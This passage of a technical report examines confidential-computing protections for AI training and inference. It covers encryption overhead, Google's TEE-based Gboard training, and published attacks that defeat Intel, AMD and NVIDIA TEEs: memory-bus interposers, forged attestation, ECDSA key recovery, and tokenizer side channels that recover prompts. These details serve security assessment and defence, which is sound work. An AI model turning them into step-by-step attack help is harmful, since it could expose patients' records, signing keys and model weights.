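Asad and Grunseid attribute their whole loss of speed to encrypted communication between GPUs, because matrix multiplication and GPU memory ran at normal speed. In the 41-billion-weight model, the GPUs communicated to combine partial sums in every layer, first of activations in the forward pass and then of the activations' gradients in the backward pass. They did not need the averaging of weight gradients described above, because tensor parallelism spread a single copy of the model over all eight GPUs. In the mixture-of-experts model, the loss came from sending tokens to experts on other GPUs and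 back.

Lost bandwidth probably explains only part of the slowdown. The bf16 step grew from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. In separate NVLink tests, the operation that combines partial sums lost 16% of its bandwidth, which makes a transfer take 19% longer. For that alone to add 1.85 seconds, the GPUs would have had to spend about 10 of the original 14 seconds waiting for transfers. The fixed delay on each exchange and the loss of multicast probably contributed too.

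Verma and Drean's results also suggest that fixed overhead matters more than the volume of encrypted gradients. LoRA has far fewer gradients to exchange than full fine-tuning but lost more throughput. They explain that LoRA does less computation per step, while the processor and GPUs still have to coordinate almost as often. Full fine-tuning lost nearly as much throughput on the H200s, which don't encrypt NVLink, as on the B300s, though the models being trained differed.

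The explanation for FP8 is less convincing. Asad and Grunseid say confidential mode slows FP8 more because communication takes up a larger share of a shorter step. But their unprotected FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, which was longer than the bf16 step. The cause may instead be the additional small operations that FP8 training needs to convert and scale numbers, since confidential mode slows small operations disproportionately. For this model, bf16 was faster with or without protection.

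### Several servers

All these measurements come from single servers, and NVIDIA's published Blackwell benchmarks cover only inference. Nobody appears to have published measurements of GPU training across several protected servers. Lee and colleagues expect the processors' encryption to become the main bottleneck in such training, because the gradients have to pass through the confidential virtual machine at each end.

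The slowdown depends heavily on the model, as a rough estimate shows. Suppose two servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-weight model and average their gradients after every step. At two bytes each, the gradients take up 82 GB, so each of a server's eight GPUs has to send about 10 GB and receive as much. If each GPU sends and then receives at 10 GB per second, this takes two seconds, not counting the network, and would lengthen a 15.8-second step by 13%. The mixture-of-experts model has about as many gradients but takes only 2.4 seconds per step, so the same transfer would nearly double its training time unless it overlapped with computation.

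NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72 protects a whole rack, which would let more GPUs exchange gradients over NVLink. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, also lists a confidential mode, announced in October 2026, for existing Grace Blackwell racks. That mode doesn't use confidential virtual machines, and customers have to build and secure the host's operating system themselves.

### Training on data from several owners

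Three hospitals may want a model trained on all their records without showing the records to one another. They can first agree on a training program to run in a TEE. Each hospital reviews the code, encrypts its records under its own key and sends the ciphertext to the server. Each hospital's key service releases the key only if attestation shows that the TEE is running the program the hospital approved. The program can decrypt the three sets of records only inside the TEE, and any hospital can stop the training by withholding its key.

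In federated learning, the data normally stays with its owners, who compute gradients or other model updates and send only those to a central server. The updates can still reveal private data, so some systems combine them inside a TEE. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated learning system for agriculture, uses confidential virtual machines for this and compares their attestation with a hash of the published software. It uses TEEs because the alternative, multi-party computation, needs too much computing power.

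### Google's keyboard models

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google uses to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. In the older system, phones computed the gradients, which limited model size. Training also had to wait until enough phones were charging and on Wi-Fi, and users couldn't check what the server did.

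In the new system, phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. The encryption key comes from a key service that runs in a cluster of TEEs. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public transparency log lists both the key service's software and an access policy for the data. The policy contains the complete Python training program and the hashes of the software that will run it. The key service gives decryption keys only to TEEs that match the policy, and is meant to make the keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days.

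The training program runs in a root TEE on AMD or Intel processors. The root checks each worker TEE's attestation and opens an encrypted channel to it, then divides the work among the workers.

The program adds random noise during training to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can depend on any one phone's data. Google expresses this limit as a number called zCDP, with lower numbers meaning stronger privacy. Because the program is public, outside experts can check how it enforces the limit.

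Replayed checkpoints are more dangerous when the program adds noise to its results. Suppose the true result is 50, and the program adds noise of 6 and releases 56. If the operator could restore an old checkpoint and repeat the round, the program might add −4 and release 46. The average of the two is 51, and averaging more repetitions would remove almost all the noise.

The key service therefore keeps a record that the operator can't roll back. Each time the program releases a result, the service also records which saved state belongs to that result. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its state after every round and releases a model every 10 rounds. If it fails during round 206, it can restart from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the model from round 200 again.

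The new system reached more phones than the old one. In training a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

The new system also needs less noise for the same privacy, because the program has all the data before it starts and can schedule when to use each phone's data. For an English model, it had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it could run for about 1,800 rounds before reusing any. Over 5,000 rounds, it used each phone's data at most three times, compared with eight in the old system. This cut the noise required at the same privacy limit by 46%.

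Google then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The new model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. Typing speed and the rate at which users corrected suggestions stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months. These are Google's own results. The privacy gain comes from better scheduling, which the TEEs make possible by letting Google store data it can't read.

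The system is still far from training a large language model. Google researchers suggested in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that moving gradient computation from phones to TEEs could make federated learning work for such models. So far, Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, while a trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger. The training ran without GPUs, on as few as 14 machines.

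A TEE failure is also more serious under the new design. Phones used to upload gradients, which the old system could combine so that the server didn't see individual ones. Now they upload the training data itself, so an attacker who breaks the TEEs could read what people typed. Even without an attack, the operator can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what they contain.

### Claims about a finished model

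A training program in a TEE can hash its input data, its starting weights and the finished model, and put those hashes in a signed report. A buyer can then check which program and files produced the model. The program has to hash everything it loads, or someone could add data that the report doesn't cover. In Google's system, the operator can supply settings at runtime that don't appear in the public log, so auditors have to confirm from the code that no setting could weaken the privacy limit.

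When several organizations each do part of the training, the buyer needs evidence for every part. Guo and Paverd (2024) point out in *ExclaveFL* that a dishonest participant in federated learning can otherwise depart from the agreed procedure unnoticed. Their system produces a signed proof for each transformation of the data and links the proofs into a graph of the whole training process. If a hospital skipped an agreed step that removes patients' names, the graph would have no valid proof of that step.

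ExclaveFL generates these proofs in TEEs that protect only integrity and hold no software-managed secrets. An attacker who can read such a TEE's memory therefore finds nothing that helps forge a proof, although the proofs still depend on the hardware's signing key.

None of this shows that the data was any good. A hospital could leave out every patient who had a bad reaction to a drug, and the hash of the remaining records would be just as valid. The company could also train twenty models, discard nineteen and show the buyer the report for the one that did best on a particular test.

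A TEE does not stop a model from memorizing its training data and repeating it to users. Differential privacy limits this, and attestation can show that the training program applied it. But how much it protects people depends on what the program counts as one contribution. If it counts each record separately, a patient with fifty records gets much weaker protection than a patient with one.

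## What can an attacker with physical access do?

Server memory comes in modules that plug into slots, so someone who can open the case can put an interposer between a module and the processor. The interposer gives them the addresses and the ciphertext on the memory bus, but not the encryption key. The attacks below exploit two gaps in server memory encryption, without breaking the AES cipher. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and the processor doesn't check that memory holds the latest version of the data.

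### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a key

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses only memory addresses, which processors send to memory unencrypted. The order of the addresses showed how an enclave was using its data. Developers can prevent this leak by writing code that accesses the same addresses in the same order whatever the secret is. Deterministic encryption undermines that defence because the ciphertexts still depend on the secret.

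For example, to sign a message with an elliptic curve, a program picks a new secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on the curve by it. To save time, it can prepare a table of small multiples of the point, split k into short chunks and look up one table entry per chunk. A careful program reads the whole table every time and keeps only the entry it needs. But if it puts that entry in the same memory location each time, equal chunks of k produce equal ciphertexts there.

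Suppose each chunk has two bits and k is 11 01 11 00. An observer might record the ciphertexts 7F, 2C, 7F and A4 at the working location. The repeated 7F shows that the first and third chunks are equal. An observer who also has a dictionary linking each ciphertext to a table entry can read all of k.

The program uses k only once, but k reveals the permanent signing key. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where:

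s = (h + r × d) / k mod n

- h is the hash of the message.
- d is the private signing key.
- n is a public constant of the curve.

One observed signature can be enough to steal the key, because anyone who knows k can calculate the key d = (s × k − h) / r mod n. For example, if n = 13, r = 3, s = 1, h = 2 and k = 4, then d = 2 / 3 mod 13. That is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 13.

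### Making two addresses lead to the same memory

An active attacker changes how the memory behaves, for example by creating an alias, a second address that reaches the same memory location but isn't covered by the processor's access checks. The host can read only ciphertext through the alias, but it can save a copy of a page and write it back after the page has changed.

The BadRAM attack created such aliases in 2024. It costs about $10 and requires access to a memory module only once, according to De Meulemeester's slides on the attack (*BadRAM*, 2025). The attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation. AMD then added a check for aliases, which Intel's server designs already had.

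Battering RAM (2025) bypassed boot-time checks for memory aliases with an interposer that creates the aliases after the server has started. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the interposer cost less than 50 euros. Intel described the result as arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that neither software nor firmware updates can fix the flaw.

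WireTap, also from 2025, recorded memory traffic without changing it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack extracted an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received a secret that the network gives only to trusted members. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

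Both attacks used DDR4 memory, which newer servers have replaced with DDR5.

### TEE.fail

A month later, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which records DDR5 traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of a memory-bus setup at around $170,000, but Chuang's team built one for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand equipment, and says that hobbyists could do the same. The attacker also needs control of the host's software, partly because the equipment records only one of the server's many memory channels. Schneier says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about 15.

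On fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, the team extracted the provisioning certification key (PCK), which certifies the key that signs a machine's attestation quotes. The machine had Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate", so a verifier would have had no reason to reject it. The PCK let the team certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. They forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at the highest trust level.

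Extracting a server's attestation key is much worse than reading one server's memory. An attacker can buy a suitable Intel server, extract its key at home and use it to forge attestation evidence for a computer that has no TEE. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the hospital's real server. They only have to get the hospital to connect to the wrong machine, or ask the model owner's key service for the key to the weights.

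Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an enclave on the Secret network and used it to get the network's master key. They did this without using the attestation keys, so better protection for Intel's attestation software would not be enough to prevent such attacks. Any program that handles a key in a predictable way could leak it like this.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running in a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding didn't prevent this because it only limits what the hypervisor can read. *TEE Anchor* notes that SGX and TDX keep attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. The keys extracted on AMD belonged to the software in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system, so the result doesn't let an attacker forge reports for other computers. But an attacker who owns a genuine AMD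 server could still divert the hospital's connection to it and extract keys there.

### Why the GPU's protection failed too

TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's confidential mode without breaking the GPU itself. In that mode, software in the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU, and the remote user relies on the processor's attestation to confirm that this software is running. An attacker who can forge the attestation can claim that the software checked the GPU when it isn't running at all.

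The attacker still needs a valid GPU report, but it can come from a genuine GPU in another computer. Chuang and colleagues presented such a report as if it described their own machine. The NVIDIA signature was real, and they used the forged processor report to attest to the connection between processor and GPU. They passed NVIDIA's attestation this way while running two applications without any TEE protection, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both used dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running software in TDX.

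If the hospital accepted this pair of reports, it would send its records to an ordinary server whose owner could read them. Encrypting the GPU's memory or its NVLink traffic wouldn't help, since the records would never reach a protected GPU.

An interposer may also expose a GPU's data even when the processor's attestation is genuine. The virtual machine's memory holds the session keys for the GPU, so an attacker who extracted them could decrypt the data in the bounce buffer. Chuang and colleagues do not report doing this.

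### The makers' replies and a new attack

AMD and Intel both consider these attacks out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigation. Intel did not issue CVEs for WireTap or Battering RAM, saying it had published the limits of its encryption in 2021. In its reply to TEE.fail, Intel listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms but did not change its position. Because there is no fix to install, a vulnerable machine can keep its "UpToDate" status.

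Intel said that TDX's cryptographic integrity mode gives additional protection against aliasing. This is plausible, because the mode's integrity tags would almost certainly expose anything the host wrote through an alias. But the tags don't stop an attacker from recording ciphertext, so they don't defend against WireTap or TEE.fail. They also don't detect replayed old data.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploits this last gap. DDR5 makes the aliasing used in Battering RAM impractical, so the DDRop interposer drops selected writes instead. The processor continues as if the memory had been updated, but the old ciphertext is still there and decrypts correctly. For example, if the hospital removed a dismissed employee from its staff list, a dropped write could leave that person's access in place.

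A DDRop attacker needs one brief visit to install the interposer and then works entirely through software. The parts cost $159. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5. Unlike TEE.fail, it runs at the memory's full speed, so it can't be detected by checking for a slower memory bus.

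The most serious results concern TDX. By dropping writes to the tables that control a virtual machine's memory, the researchers gave a machine of their own access to any physical address. What they could do with this access depends on the integrity mode:

- In logical integrity mode, the default, they read another virtual machine's private memory. They also switched a victim into debug mode, which lets the host copy its memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, because they could only replace the setting with unpredictable data. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's attestation stayed the same.
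- In either mode, they could change the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled. The processor would then sign a genuine report with a false measurement, and a machine with a backdoor would pass as the approved one.

Cryptographic integrity is therefore worth turning on, since it blocks tampering with another customer's virtual machine. But a remote user still can't rely on the measurement in an attestation report if the machine's owner may have installed such a device. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited. It adds that Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models and that no simple software patch is possible.

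| Attack | Method | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Creates aliases with an altered memory module | About $10 | Broke SEV-SNP's attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Creates aliases while the server runs | Under €50 | Read and changed SGX memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Records DDR4 traffic | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Records DDR5 traffic | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX attestation, and extracted keys from a SEV-SNP virtual machine |
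| DDRop (2026) | Drops writes to DDR5 | $159 | Read TDX memory and forged a launch measurement |

### Would better encryption help?

Chuang and colleagues see deterministic encryption as a fundamental problem. If the ciphertext changed with every write, as it did in Intel's first SGX processors, an observer couldn't build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to plaintexts.

Adding a random value to each encryption and storing it next to the ciphertext would not by itself stop DDRop. If an attacker dropped the next write, the old ciphertext and its old random value would still match. To detect this, the processor needs a trustworthy record of the latest version, such as the counter tree that Intel gave up when it extended SGX to large servers.

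De Meulemeester's slides list strong cryptography as one of two principled remedies, but say that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned it. *TEE Anchor*, from a Japanese confidential-computing company, calls it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix. The company has some interest in that conclusion because it proposes an alternative, but Intel's statement that microcode can't change the encryption engine supports the conclusion for existing servers. Storing keys next to changing counters, as AMD suggests to developers, hides repeated values but doesn't restore a dropped write.

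### Checking where a machine is

Since the hardware can't stop these attacks, the remaining option is to keep attackers away from it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argued a few months before WireTap that users must trust the physical location of a confidential virtual machine. But ordinary attestation identifies the processor and the software, but not the machine's location.

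*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compared cloud providers in 2026 and found that they differ in whether they sign evidence of where a virtual machine is running. Microsoft signs evidence that a virtual machine is running in Azure, but the underlying TDX measurement covers Microsoft's own software instead of the customer's. Google provided no such signature for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines, though work on one was reportedly under way. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a TDX attestation that looks just like one from Google's data center.

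Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose combining the processor's usual report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component whose certificate the cloud provider issues. Both reports contain measurements of the software that started, and the verifier checks that they match. This should catch an operator who runs the virtual machine at home and forwards the TPM requests to an honest cloud server. The researchers built a version for TDX servers on Google Cloud.

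However, their security analysis assumes that the attacker can't forge the processor's signatures, so it doesn't cover someone with a stolen Intel key, who could write a processor report to match the TPM's.

A list of approved processors protects better against stolen keys. Every processor has a unique identifier, which the verifier can read from the attestation report or the maker's certificates. In *TEE Anchor*, an organization signs the identifiers of the machines it manages, and the verifier rejects any machine without such a signature. If an attacker steals a key from their own server, Intel's certificate still ties that key to the server's identifier, which isn't on the list. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX.

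Several versions of this idea exist:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Available, but apparently only to cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Draft specification and early tools |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organization | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | Prototype |
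| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organizations with a shared register | Individually registered machines | People check machines in person, and automated checks are planned |

Bronk and colleagues updated the draft for Intel's scheme in July 2026. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced a first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers an owner needs to sign.

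A machine on the list may already be compromised, because someone could extract its processor's key or hide an interposer in the server before the data center receives it. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting a platform's attestation data at deployment, which helps against stolen keys but not against hidden hardware. The organization also has to revoke its signature when it sells a machine, or the buyer gets a server that hospitals still trust.

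A list of approved data centers does not stop an attack inside one of them. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. Large providers make such attacks difficult, but a small hosting company may have little more than a locked door. Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, so a technician there would probably need help to install an interposer without leaving a trace.

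Like Glaze, the former Google engineer, Rezabek and colleagues rely on a cloud provider's fear of losing its reputation to deter physical attacks. That is probably reasonable when a large provider holds one hospital's records, but less certain when it holds the weights of a leading AI model, which might be valuable enough for a government to recruit or compel an insider. If the model runs at the hospital, the model owner's concern is that the hospital itself might attack the machine, and a location check only confirms that the machine is within the hospital's reach.

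### Is memory inside the GPU package safer?

De Meulemeester's other principled remedy is highly integrated memory, which leaves no slot for an interposer. According to the slides, it is inflexible and limited in size. AI GPUs already use it, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor.

HBM is almost certainly harder to tap than a server's memory modules. None of the attacks above touched it, and nobody appears to have published an attack that reads HBM traffic on a working data-center GPU, so this physical protection has had little public testing. An attacker who did reach an H100's memory would find the weights and the patient's record in plaintext, while an attacker on a server's memory bus still has to work around encryption.

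Research on other chips shows that an attacker can get past the package. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker who removes the lid and grinds the silicon thinner can watch the transistors switch from the back of the chip. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that a researcher used optical probing to recover part of the protected configuration data from an older AMD programmable chip. AMD called this attack outside the threat model too. The company has since announced programmable chips, for uses such as defense systems, with a second piece of silicon that covers the back and detects tampering. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. The results don't show that the method would work on a GPU or its HBM.

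Opening a GPU package to reach its HBM takes far more skill than plugging in a board, and a failed attempt may destroy an expensive GPU. But the estimated cost of tapping server memory fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000 in five years. A model owner whose weights must stay secret for several years shouldn't assume that HBM will remain as hard to reach as it seems now.

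## What can a malicious host learn or change through software?

A host that can't read the hospital's records can still find out which parts of memory the virtual machine uses, and when. This requires only control of the server's software, not an interposer. Processor makers leave software developers to defend against such side channels, which researchers have used to recover entire prompts. Flaws in the processors or their firmware have also let the host interfere with a virtual machine directly.

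### How access patterns reveal data

Suppose a program looks up each of a patient's drugs in a dictionary that has warfarin on one page of memory and insulin on another. A host that knows the layout and sees the program use the warfarin page can guess that the patient takes warfarin, even though the dictionary and the patient's record are both encrypted.

The host can see which memory pages a program uses because it still manages the server's memory. It sometimes has to withdraw a page from a virtual machine briefly, for example to move it. If the virtual machine tries to use that page in the meantime, the processor pauses the virtual machine and notifies the host which page it needs. A malicious host can withdraw pages repeatedly to record the order in which the program uses them.

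A 4 KB page may hold hundreds of dictionary entries. The processor's caches reveal memory accesses more precisely, down to a single 64-byte line. The host and the virtual machine share these caches, so activity in one changes how long the other's memory accesses take. Memory encryption doesn't hide this, because the signal comes from the addresses and timing rather than the contents.

Prompts are more exposed than weights. Software often uses text to decide which memory address to read next, whereas the addresses read in a matrix multiplication don't depend on the values of the weights.

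### TDXRay

Intel designed TDX to make this kind of observation difficult. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, nevertheless found four ways to observe memory use:

- The TDX module lets the host block a page temporarily. When the virtual machine next needs the page, the host learns its address.
- When the host reads a line of private memory, it gets only a fixed value, but the time this takes depends on what the virtual machine did with that line. On one processor, the read took about 350 clock cycles if the virtual machine had not touched the line and over 150 more if it had read it. A write caused a still longer delay.
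- The host can put the same read inside a hardware transaction, a group of memory operations that the processor either completes or cancels as a whole. The processor cancels it if the virtual machine has the line in the nearest cache, so the host doesn't need a precise clock.
- A power-saving instruction lets the host's processor core sleep until something accesses a chosen line. It also wakes when a virtual machine accesses private memory.

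The researchers found these effects on three generations of Intel server processors (a Xeon Silver 4510, a Xeon Gold 6526Y and a Xeon 6736P). Their tool, also called TDXRay, combines page blocking with a cache signal to record which cache lines a virtual machine uses. It runs entirely on the host and requires no change to the virtual machine.

They first tried it on a version of AES that uses lookup tables, a standard target for such tests. With the best signals, they recovered part of the first key byte in all 1,000 attempts, each in under a fifth of a second. So the signal is clear, but OpenSSL disables this version of AES by default because of its known leaks.

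### How tokenization gives a prompt away

Tokenization is a better target because ordinary AI software does it for every prompt. The tokenizer converts each piece of text into a number from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps the vocabulary in a hash map, which assigns every piece of text to one of many short lists, called buckets.

In one example from the paper, the tokenizer looks up "Hello". The word hashes to bucket 2,813, and the tokenizer compares it with that bucket's entries in order. The first entry, "PAINT", doesn't match, but the second, "Hello", does, so the tokenizer stops there. A host that knows the vocabulary and sees which two entries the tokenizer touched can work out that the word was "Hello". Repeating this for every lookup recovers the prompt.

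The vocabulary is rarely secret, because a company that adapts a public model usually reuses the model's tokenizer, even if it keeps the new weights private. The attacker still has to find where the entries are in the virtual machine's memory, by sending its own prompts and watching which memory pages they access. For Llama 3.2, whose 128,256 tokens filled 2,175 pages, this took about six hours and slowed the server roughly tenfold. The result stays valid until the program restarts, so one search can expose many users.

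Hornetz and colleagues then tried to recover 500 one-sentence questions, each from a single trace. The trace also contains fragments the tokenizer tried and rejected, so they had another language model, GPT5-nano, pick out the original question. They scored each result as follows:

similarity = 1 − d / L

- d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the recovered text into the original.
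- L is the length of the longer of the two texts.

For example, recovering "penicilin" instead of "penicillin" takes one insertion in a word of ten letters, so the similarity is 90%.

In a second experiment, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles. A detail counted as stolen only if it appeared exactly in the raw trace, without any help from a language model.

| Result | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) |
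|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles that revealed complete credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles that revealed the Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

A user would hardly notice the attack. Even under observation, tokenizing a question took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

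All the prompt experiments ran on the Xeon 6736P, in a virtual machine with one processor core and 8 GB of memory. The model also ran on the processor, using llama.cpp, without a GPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue convincingly that GPU protection would make no difference, because tokenization normally happens on the processor before the GPU gets any data. It is less clear how well the attack would work on a busy server that tokenizes many users' prompts at once on several cores, or with the tokenizers of vLLM and SGLang, which may arrange their vocabularies differently. The accuracy figures also assume that the attacker has already found the vocabulary.

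The model's answers may leak in the same way when software turns token numbers back into text. Hornetz and colleagues expect this but didn't test it.

### What it would cost to stop the leak

The most thorough software defence is an oblivious map, a data structure whose visible memory accesses look the same whichever entry the program looks up. Hornetz and colleagues tested one holding Llama 3.2's vocabulary on a desktop processor. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary hash map, depending on the space allowed per entry.

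Even with that slowdown, a lookup took only microseconds, and for short prompts, running the model takes far longer. Long prompts are more of a problem, because a tokenizer checks many fragments to find the right ones. If it made ten lookups per token at 5 microseconds each, the lookups for a patient's file of 10,000 tokens would take half a second. Hornetz and colleagues think a more efficient method is possible for long prompts but leave it to future work.

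The map also needs entries of a fixed size, and a smaller size excludes the longest tokens. With 32 bytes per entry, 3,976 of the 128,256 tokens don't fit, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text. With 8 bytes, that share rises to 10%.

A secret, random hash function would add less overhead. The attacker could no longer calculate which entries share a bucket, but might still learn the arrangement by other means, so the researchers don't consider this a complete solution. If the service accepts token numbers, the hospital could also tokenize records on its own computers and send only those numbers. This would probably prevent the leak described above.

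If the model itself runs on the processor, fixing the tokenizer isn't enough. The model uses each token's number to select a row from a table, and other researchers have exploited that lookup.

The researchers notified Intel and six companies that use or offer confidential AI services in November 2025. Intel replied in an April announcement that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels (*TDXRay*, 2026). AMD, whose chips have different interfaces, also responded in a May bulletin, calling the techniques known and out of scope for SEV-SNP and advising developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets (*TDXRay*, 2026).

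Software can stop this leak, as Intel says, but the hospital is protected only if its provider has replaced the tokenizer. A provider that runs standard software may still expose every prompt to the host, even in a correctly attested virtual machine.

### What the host sees of GPU traffic

The host can also watch the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. On an H100 in confidential mode, Gu and colleagues found that the contents of the driver's commands were encrypted, but much of the information about them was not. They identified six paths for data and looked for gaps in each:

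| Path | What they observed | What might be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Readable queue positions, sequence numbers and message sizes | Reordering, repeating or skipping commands |
| The driver's memory transfers through the GSP | Large transfers take longer than small ones | Inferring sizes or activity from the timing |
| Reports of memory faults | A readable pointer that moves when a fault occurs | Noticing that a program has failed |
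| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Readable queue positions and completion signals during setup | Redirecting the GPU to other commands, though it checks signatures |
| Commands to erase memory | Readable commands and completion signals | Forging a completion signal |
| CUDA | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

The evidence for the first path is the most direct. Gu and colleagues read the shared memory from the hypervisor and found the queue's bookkeeping in plaintext, including the two pointers that mark where to read and write next. Anyone who controls the host can also change those pointers. Gu and colleagues argue that this could alter the order of commands, but they don't report using it to make a GPU do anything harmful.

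Transfer times can distinguish large transfers from small ones but don't reveal an exact size. Among 4,394 transfers, those of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The researchers measured these times in the driver, inside the virtual machine. A host would have to infer them from activity in the shared queue. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't demonstrate it.

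A forged completion signal could make the driver treat memory as erased when the GPU hasn't erased it. The danger to other customers should be small, because the GPU is assigned to one virtual machine at a time and a reset erases its memory before the next customer can use it.

Gu and colleagues reported no readable prompts or weights on any of these paths. The host can still see when encrypted data arrives in the bounce buffer and how much there is. If a server handles one request at a time and copies back one token per step, counting the copies would probably reveal the length of the answer. A large batch of requests would obscure this.

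Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information and either making the commands take constant time or adding random delays. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a response, so it is unclear which gaps it intends to close.

### Flaws that let the host interfere

Careful programming can prevent a leak through access patterns, but it can't protect a virtual machine from a processor that executes its program incorrectly. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such a flaw in AMD's processors.

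A running program stores temporary values in an area of memory called the stack, along with the addresses it should return to after each subtask. The stack pointer marks the program's current place in the stack. If the pointer moves unexpectedly, the program may use the wrong value or return to the wrong address. In the earlier example, the program could then accept a dismissed employee's request for patient records.

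AMD's processors have an undocumented configuration bit that affects how they track the stack pointer. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the processor failed to stop the hypervisor from setting this bit. When a core was running two threads at once, the hypervisor could then corrupt the stack pointer of a virtual machine on that core. Researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2026) say a malicious host can use this to run its own code inside the virtual machine and gain higher privileges there. Such code could read the records despite memory encryption.

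The flaw affects chips from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD rated its severity as low and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025. The rating is a poor guide for the hospital because flaws usually score lower when the attacker needs administrator rights, and a confidential virtual machine is supposed to withstand an attacker who has those rights.

Much of the risk on Intel's side lies in the TDX module. Version 1.5 can move a running virtual machine to another server and run one virtual machine inside another. Google reports in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) that these features added 34,862 lines of code. All of that code belongs to the trusted computing base.

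Google and Intel spent five months of 2025 examining the new features and found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has since fixed, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* (2026). The review also listed 35 other weaknesses and suggestions. An Intel advisory on the module describes a common type of error, a read past the end of an area of memory, that could disclose information to the hypervisor (CVE-2025-27940).

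Intel also defends against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a virtual machine after every instruction to see what it does. When the TDX module detects signs of this, it lets a random number of instructions run. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues got around this defence in *TDXploit* (2025) by predicting the random numbers. Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour. That is far too slow to follow a large model, but stealing a short secret, such as a login code or a signing key, may take few steps. Hornetz and colleagues report that Intel has announced plans to fix the problem.

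### Attacks between tenants on a GPU

Recent GPU research mostly concerns a different attacker, another customer who runs programs on the same GPU or server. This research doesn't break confidential mode, but it shows what the hardware can leak.

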